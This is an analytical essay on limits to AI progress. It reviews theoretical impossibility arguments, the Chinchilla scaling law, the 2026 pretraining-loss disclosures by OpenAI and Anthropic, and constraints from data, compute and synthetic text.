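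Engineers can know that something is possible without knowing how to build it or what it would cost. The Sun shows that sustained nuclear fusion is possible, but it holds its fuel together with the gravity of 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms of gas, and nobody can build a reactor that way. Evolution took billions of years to produce the brain, and no one has shown that training a network on text leads to the same abilities at an affordable price. The brain also isn't direct evidence about whether abilities well beyond the human level are possible.

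The argument must also get from "matter can do this" to "a computer can do this". For this step, optimists usually rely on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical process. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject this use of the principle in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They also stress that people act in non-ergodic environments, where records of the past, however long, don't reliably represent what comes next.

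Landgrebe and Smith's premise is plausible for exact prediction, since nobody can calculate what a given person will say next Tuesday. But a machine doesn't have to predict a person to do that person's job, just as one accountant can replace another without predicting her. People cope with changing environments without an accurate model of them. For the conclusion to follow, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no machine can do what people do instead, and the impossibility of exact prediction doesn't establish that.

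### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they have not seen when their performance is averaged over every possible rule connecting inputs to answers.

For example, suppose each input consists of two yes-or-no facts, so there are four possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct answers for three of them. Only two rules fit those answers, one giving "yes" for the fourth input and the other "no". If all rules are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method the learner uses.

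The theorems rule out a learner that works well without assuming anything about the world. They apply to people too, who can still learn because the world is far more regular than a rule picked at random. A method succeeds when its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others, suits the regularities in its data. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, which are easy to train on photographs because they look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. The theorems provide no evidence that a bias suited to general intelligence can't be found, although people may never find one.

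### Gödel, Turing and human insight

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so a perfect checker cannot exist. A checker can still be right about most of the programs people write and give no answer for the rest.

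Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, then some true statement about numbers cannot be proved from it. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can still see that the statement is true, and that the human mind must therefore be more than a machine that derives theorems from axioms.

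Gödel's statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, so a mathematician who cannot be sure of their consistency cannot be sure of the statement either. If the axioms were those behind her own reasoning, she would have to know that her reasoning was sound. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, list this as a core objection to Lucas and Penrose, and they prove a narrower result.

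According to one theorem, no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Here, an accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". A trusted system is one that some group of people assume is accurate. A human-level system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses a program, named after Gödel, that takes two inputs: another program, and a step-by-step record of the AI system examining it. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "this program always stops", the Gödel program runs the other program and then outputs something different from its result. Otherwise it stops at once. If the AI system is accurate, the Gödel program only runs programs that stop, so it always stops too. People who trust the system can therefore prove that the Gödel program always stops.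 But the system can never give that verdict itself. If it did, someone could feed the Gödel program a copy of itself along with the record, and its output would have to differ from its own output.

The theorem rules out an infallible, trusted system that can do everything its users can. But the problem the system can't solve is about the system itself, and a second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could write out the same proof. The theorem therefore doesn't show that people have an ability machines lack. It also doesn't rule out systems that occasionally make mistakes, as human experts do.

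### Why some errors by language models are unavoidable

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues prove that the usual training goals lead to some errors even if the training data contain none. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had shown in a 2024 theorem how this happens with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

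Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about a fifth of the birthdays in fresh text of the same kind will be missing from the training text. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur in such text. A calibrated model will therefore put about a fifth of its probability on birthdays that weren't in its training text. The training text doesn't show which of these are right, and for any one person 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

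This rules out any model, whatever its architecture, that matches the statistics of its training text and never invents a fact. A model can still avoid inventing facts by answering "I don't know" to some questions, but it then no longer matches those statistics. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination partly to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores better by guessing.

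The 2024 theorem also uses an unusual definition of error. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later study of the same framework, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating if it can produce any statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Even a true and original discovery would count. The definition works well for facts such as birthdays, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about whether models can do research.

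### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim. It claims to prove that building a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps needs 10,000, but one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. If the proof is correct, better algorithms and more computers won't help much.

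They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them, and the examples contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. In symbols, for a randomly drawn situation *s*:

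Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the ones a human might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description in bits. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, chance is 50%. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, Ingenia's program would need to be right only 50.01% of the time, and she may fail on some attempts to produce it.

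Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this is too hard, because a fast method for it would also solve a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved hard in 2022. In that problem, someone is given a source of questions with yes-or-no answers and a promise. Either some short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is the case. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on examples from the source, test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If it beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, none does. But Hirahara's problem has no fast solution, so neither does Ingenia's. (This relies on a standard, unproved assumption a little stronger than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve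 even though their solutions are easy to check.)

They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like only because people test it too loosely. In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write more colourfully that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

Guerzhoy objects that the data change partway through the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce Ingenia's task with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could generate. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's artificial data. It would then not help solve Hirahara's problem, and the contradiction would disappear. If Ingenia's method has to work on every possible source, the proof works, but the result is old. Computer scientists have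 known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. For instance, cryptographers design hash functions, which scramble data, so that their outputs reveal no usable pattern.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can already do. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to people, so the same proof would work if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection. It would then show that nobody can learn to label those photographs, but the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom learned to label them. The same argument would even make it intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

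The objection succeeds against the published proof. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty because they gave Ingenia perfect data and a very low standard to meet. But they also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on every source, so the result is not a lower bound.

A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour contains something unlearnable. One way would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including those that scramble data beyond recovery. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations on paper, and that a learner that sees the intermediate steps has a much easier job. Examples that leave out the steps, or a secret key, may be impossible to learn from, but the missing information would be the cause. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

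Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof. The review by van Rooij and Guest restates the theorem as established and doesn't address his objection. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from the existence of people. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

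This argument is weaker than his first. Intractability describes how the computation required grows as problems get larger, and one success at one size, after billions of years of evolution, is little evidence about that growth. Children are a more direct problem for van Rooij and colleagues, who grant that thinking is a form of computation and allow Ingenia any learning method. Yet every child acquires human-like behaviour largely by watching and listening to people. Evolution has given children a brain prepared for the task, but the theorem does not rule out giving Ingenia a similar inductive bias.

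### Hard problems with easy cases

Complexity theorists usually classify a problem by its worst cases. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to find values for yes-or-no variables that meet every condition on a list. No known method is fast on every list. But if each condition mentions only two variables, as in "*a* or *b*", the problem is easy. Setting *a* to "no" forces *b* to be "yes", which may force another variable, and a program can follow these chains quickly to a solution or a contradiction. With three variables, as in "*a* or *b* or *c*", setting *a* to "no" still leaves a choice between *b* and *c*, and the choices multiply. Guerzhoy compares van Rooij and colleagues' reasoning to calling a particular list hard because satisfiability is hard in general, without checking whether that list is one of the easy ones.

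In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that finding weights to fit arbitrary training data is NP-complete, and so as hard as satisfiability, even for a neural network of three units. Developers can still train networks with billions of weights because they don't need the best possible weights and their data are far from arbitrary.

Some problems seem to be hard in nearly every case. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large, randomly chosen primes. If that difficulty is real, greater intelligence won't make factoring these numbers easy on an ordinary computer. No one has proved whether learning human-like behaviour is hard, like factoring, or feasible, like labelling photographs. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever builds a human-level language system, they will do so before anyone proves it is possible.

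## Is training larger models on more data still paying off?

For most of the past decade, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. People have argued since at least 2022 about whether this still works. The argument depends on a formula that researchers fitted to hundreds of training runs, and on loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose until late 2026.

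### The scaling law

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The losses closely followed a formula of a kind that researchers call a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- *L* is the pretraining loss, the model's average surprise per token (a word or part of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives "chocolate" some probability. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.3 for 10%.
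- *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. It is above zero because nobody can always tell which word comes next.
- *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows, and the constant *A* sets its scale.
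- *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss that comes from limited text, with *B* and β in the same roles.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. Halving the loss due to model size means doubling *N*<sup>α</sup>, which takes 2<sup>1/0.34</sup>, or about 7.7, times as many parameters. Halving the loss due to limited data takes 2<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 12, times as much text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so halving both parts of the loss takes about 90 times as much computing.

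The table applies the 2022 constants (*E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7) to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, and to two hypothetical successors.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
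| 540 billion | 17 trillion | about 90 | 0.042 | 0.082 | 1.81 |
| 4.1 trillion | 200 trillion | about 8,000 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 1.75 |

The first 90-fold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.12. The next one lowers it by only 0.06.

This curve can look like steady success or a dead end, depending on the scale of its axes. On logarithmic axes, where each mark is ten times the one before, the part of the loss above *E* falls in a straight line. Every tenfold increase in training compute removes about 30% of it, if developers increase model size and data in the right proportions. On ordinary axes, with compute along the bottom, the same line drops steeply and then looks almost flat. Optimists and critics are describing the same formula, but optimists tend to stress how regular the improvement is and critics how much it costs.

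In the formula, the loss keeps falling towards *E* without ever reaching it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute is growing about elevenfold a year. At that rate, a 90-fold increase takes a little under two years, provided that text, chips and money don't run out first. But the formula only summarises experiments, and it may not hold for models thousands of times larger than the ones Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

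Some of the 2022 constants were also wrong. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, read the data points off a published chart and tried to repeat the fit. The published constants matched the points poorly. They implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. The published error ranges were so narrow that justifying them would have required more than 600,000 training runs. The original team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

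Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gave an α of about 0.35 and a β of about 0.37. With these exponents, halving the loss due to limited data takes about 6.7 times as much text instead of 12, and halving both parts takes about 50 times as much computing instead of 90. The corrected curve has the same shape as the original.

Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes three estimates of this reduction, ranging from slightly under threefold to about fourfold a year. A new model can therefore reach a lower loss than last year's without being any larger, so a falling loss doesn't by itself show that increasing model size helps.

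### The "wall"

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that predicting words better is not the same as comprehension, and that scaling laws are only observations, which might stop holding as Moore's law arguably had. Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that leading figures in the field ridiculed him. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." A year after the article, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much more capable than GPT-3.5, and for a while Marcus looked plainly wrong.

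The doubts came back in November 2024, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The investor Marc Andreessen said current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Altman answered on social media that "there is no wall". Microsoft was then OpenAI's biggest backer, and its head, Satya Nadella, thought some scepticism was healthy because scaling laws "are not physical laws". OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

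By then OpenAI had found other things to scale. In September 2024 it had released o1, a model it trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Developers could now do more reinforcement learning and let a finished model reason for longer on each question. Marcus accepted that this would help for a time, but he expected the gains to come mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and so produce large amounts of reliable training data.

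The loss figures OpenAI published two years later largely support the 2024 reports. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Altman was still right about the models' abilities, which kept rising even though the loss barely moved. Marcus had warned of the reverse, that loss might fall without a matching gain in real ability.

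One of Marcus's later examples is weaker evidence against the scaling law than it seems. Elon Musk said that his company xAI had trained Grok 3 with 15 times as much computing as Grok 2, and Marcus soon caught Grok 3 inventing an earthquake and mislabelling the parts of a bicycle. But by the 2022 constants, 15 times as much computing removes only about a third of the loss above *E*, so a model that improved exactly as the scaling law predicts would still make plenty of mistakes. The example does count against the people Marcus was mainly arguing with, who had said that scale alone would produce general intelligence.

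### The loss figures of late 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, so people should track progress in pretraining. OpenAI measures the loss on a sample of its own code excluded from its training data. Public tests are less reliable for this purpose. Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, explains that training data often includes test questions or close variants of them, so a higher score may reflect memory.

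overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The table adds those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from Anthropic's reply. It also translates each loss into the probability that a model would have to give every correct token to score the same.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
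| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

(Hoffmann and colleagues' losses are much higher because they used ordinary text, which is harder to predict than code.)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times.

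The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly changed until GPT-5.2. The straight line behind the figure of 0.022 a year also makes this look like slow, steady progress.

Part of the pause could come from a change in how OpenAI measures loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a model gives each of two successive tokens a probability of 50%, which is a surprise of 0.69 per token. If a new tokenizer merges the two into one, an equally good model gives the merged token a probability of 25%, which is a surprise of 1.39. A switch to longer tokens can therefore hide an improvement. However, the tokenizer change would not explain why the loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

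The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a possible problem with measuring progress on a test made of code. Recent models train on more code, so they would do better on such a test even if they had improved less at everything else. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a November 2026 study by Ivanov, provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of openly available models on code, on web pages and on a mixture of other texts, using only material written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. But the models came from companies other than OpenAI, which admits that its own test sample is small.

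### Acceleration or backlog?

If the fall since February is real, it could mean that pretraining research has sped up and will continue at the new pace, perhaps because AI systems now help with it. It could also mean that OpenAI was catching up after a delay, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong. gw writes that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, which is widely known among people who follow the industry, while it kept finding research improvements and acquiring chips. By this account, OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained several larger models in quick succession.

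The dates fit this account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that about five or six months passed between Spud and the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time for another big run without any speed-up in research. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

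Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, because a backlog at OpenAI would not affect them. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4, 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This is partly because Anthropic's loss was still falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies use different test data, so their losses are not directly comparable.

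This suggests that both explanations are partly right. A backlog would explain OpenAI's sharper bend, but not a faster fall at Anthropic. That faster fall may not be real, since Anthropic's bend is faint enough that data from a few more models could erase it.

The choice between them greatly affects forecasts. At the pace since February 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. At the earlier pace, it would take almost three years. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to 0.76 in late 2026 falls by about 0.06 a year, and on that trend the same drop would take one year. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to it.

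Either way, the flat years at OpenAI were not a technical barrier. If the company had trouble with its large training runs, that was a bottleneck that has now passed. Raschka similarly thinks pretraining never stopped improving but became boring, and attention moved to reinforcement learning. He would still like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. Without it, outsiders can see that OpenAI's loss is falling again, but not how much compute each step took or how much of the improvement came from larger models rather than better methods.

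### Why loss and ability disagree

Benchmark scores, however, have risen. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has recently been rising by about 16.6 points a year. To look for changes in pace, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data from the ECI and three other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the scores of later models.

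Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. The exception was WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. It also notes that the three measures where progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Marcus had expected roughly this pattern.

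So the ECI sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. METR sees no change in the ECI's pace in early 2026, when the loss began to fall sharply. A recent change might not show up in the ECI, because the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, a score of 157.9, with a range from about 155 to 165, which is wide enough to hide several months of progress.

Reinforcement learning explains the earlier mismatch and how o3 could outscore GPT-4o by 22 points at almost the same loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts each token separately, whereas a benchmark usually lets the model write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. If a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will solve the problem about 37% of the time. If reinforcement learning teaches the model to notice and correct half of its mistakes, the success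 rate rises to about 61%, while the pretrained model's loss does not change.

In a note of December 5, 2026, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR used this difference to offer a possible explanation of the whole pattern. They proposed that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many output tokens. Models can use tokens freely in benchmark indices such as the ECI, so their scores depend on both abilities, while the loss reflects only prediction. If OpenAI's gains came mainly from better use of long reasoning until 2025 and mainly from better prediction in 2026, the ECI could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell. METR labels the idea a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. A fair test would compare old and new models on the same tasks with a fixed token limit.

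The ECI's acceleration may also be less general than it appears. In a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page, nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. The 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models kept to their old pace until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, both came from one new method, and people who count them as separate accelerations are likely to expect another too soon.

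Ivanov's study gives the best available estimate of how much each source of progress contributes. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date, using 19 openly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of the progress therefore accompanied better pretraining, and the rest came from something other than lower loss, such as reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

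Ivanov estimated that if companies agreed to cap their pretraining loss, progress would fall by at most about half. The same estimate would apply if pretraining stopped improving for technical reasons. It assumes that the best closed models behave like open ones, which Ivanov says is far from certain. It also describes a period when developers could improve pretraining and reinforcement learning at once. If pretraining stalled, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. That might speed up the rest of progress, or the gains from reinforcement learning might shrink because the base model was no longer improving.

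## Will data, chips, electricity or money run out?

Pretraining needs text and computing, and reinforcement learning and long reasoning need still more computing. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates the largest training run that each of four limits, taken separately, would allow by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

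| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 10,000 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 45,000 |
| Data | 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 100,000 |
| Time for signals to pass through the model and between chips | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 1.5 million |

These central estimates have wide ranges. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, which would take it to roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's by 2030. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that this was feasible if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Since then, companies have committed the money, memory chips have become scarce, and developers have begun to use much of their computing for things other than pretraining.

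### How much human text is left

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of the supply of text. They estimated that the web pages search engines index hold about 510 trillion tokens. After removing text too poor to train on and allowing for the rest to be used several times, they arrived at the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

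At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on *D* tokens has *D*/20 parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the run takes 6 × *D* × *D*/20, or 0.3*D*<sup>2</sup>, operations. For 300 trillion tokens, the total is 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, so text alone would run short well before electricity. Sevilla and colleagues' higher figure for data also counts images, video and sound.

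The largest models of 2025 took a little over 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, an essay by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. At that rate, a run 270 times larger would come about three and a half years later, in 2028 or 2029. Villalobos and colleagues thought the text would probably run out between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as their central date.

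Developers can also use up the text sooner, because they often train a smaller model on more text than that ratio calls for. They do this because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, a training run of only 5.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations would use up the same 300 trillion tokens, about a year earlier.

The amount of usable text depends on how good it has to be. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, notes that leading models already train on tens of trillions. Developers have therefore run out of good text by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, but have used perhaps a tenth of the stock by Villalobos and colleagues' estimate. Training on 30 times as much text takes 900 times as much computing, so the difference between the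 estimates moves the date when text runs out by about four years.

So far, a shortage of text is hard to see in training results. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, the first year of the period in which Villalobos and colleagues projected the shortage, than in the previous three years. The company has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found more text, generated some, or learned more from the text it had.

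### Repeating and cleaning text

The cheapest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this is worth in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

*D*<sub>eff</sub> = *U* × [1 + *R*\* × (1 − e<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>)]

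Here *U* is the amount of unique text, and *R* is the number of times the model sees it again after the first pass. The constant *R*\*, estimated at about 15.4, determines how quickly repetition loses its value.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh text (one pass = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text four times is almost as good as training on four times as much text. After about 16 passes, each further pass adds little. But their largest models had around 9 billion parameters. Larger models memorise text more easily, so they may stop benefiting from repetition sooner. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repetition, so a developer can't multiply it by 16.

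Other methods use extra computing to learn more from the same text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, which discourages memorising. They also combined the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that the two changes together could match standard training with about a fifth of the text. They worked with 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, and no one outside the large laboratories can easily test whether the saving holds at full scale.

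Developers also discard duplicates and low-quality pages. Stanford HAI reports that choosing the most informative text often works better than training on everything. Its main example is Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It describes Olmo as comparable on several benchmarks to Grok 4, which is almost 90 times the size. That description is generous, because Stanford HAI's chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78.1% on a 2025 high-school mathematics contest and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%, which means Olmo got three times as many problems wrong. The gap is still small for such a difference in size, though much of Olmo's performance may come from training after pretraining.

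### Training on synthetic data

A model can also write text for other models to learn from. The supply is unlimited, but each round of training can lose information. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every thousand words of ordinary text, and a model writes a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on that sample can't learn the word, and neither can any later model in the chain. In this process, which researchers call model collapse, uncommon words, facts and styles disappear first, and each generation's mistakes pass to the next.

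Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models can get worse when each is trained on text written by the previous one. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for those articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation, the models got only slightly worse.

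Keeping the old data makes a large difference, as Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model, where they could calculate the error exactly. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If each generation's output is added to everything that came before, the newest batch makes up a smaller and smaller share of the whole. The error is then the original error multiplied by at most

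1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds π<sup>2</sup>/6, or about 1.64. Small language models showed the same pattern. Developers still have their old copies of the web, so they are closer to this second case. That matters because AI has generated slightly more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to a study by the marketing firm Graphite that Stanford HAI cites.

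To improve, rather than just avoid collapse, a model needs information beyond its own output. In mathematics and programming, a checker can supply it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind. If it tries each one 20 times, it will solve about 88% of them at least once. A program can discard the wrong answers, and training on the right ones makes the model more likely to succeed on its first try. Bengio and colleagues point out that recent reasoning models learned from millions of solutions checked this way. They see a greater danger of collapse in creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypotheses, where no program can reliably tell good work from bad.

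Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the resulting models are no better than those trained on real text. Models trained only on synthetic text have done well when they were small or had a narrow task. Stanford HAI considers the evidence for using synthetic text much stronger in training after pretraining.

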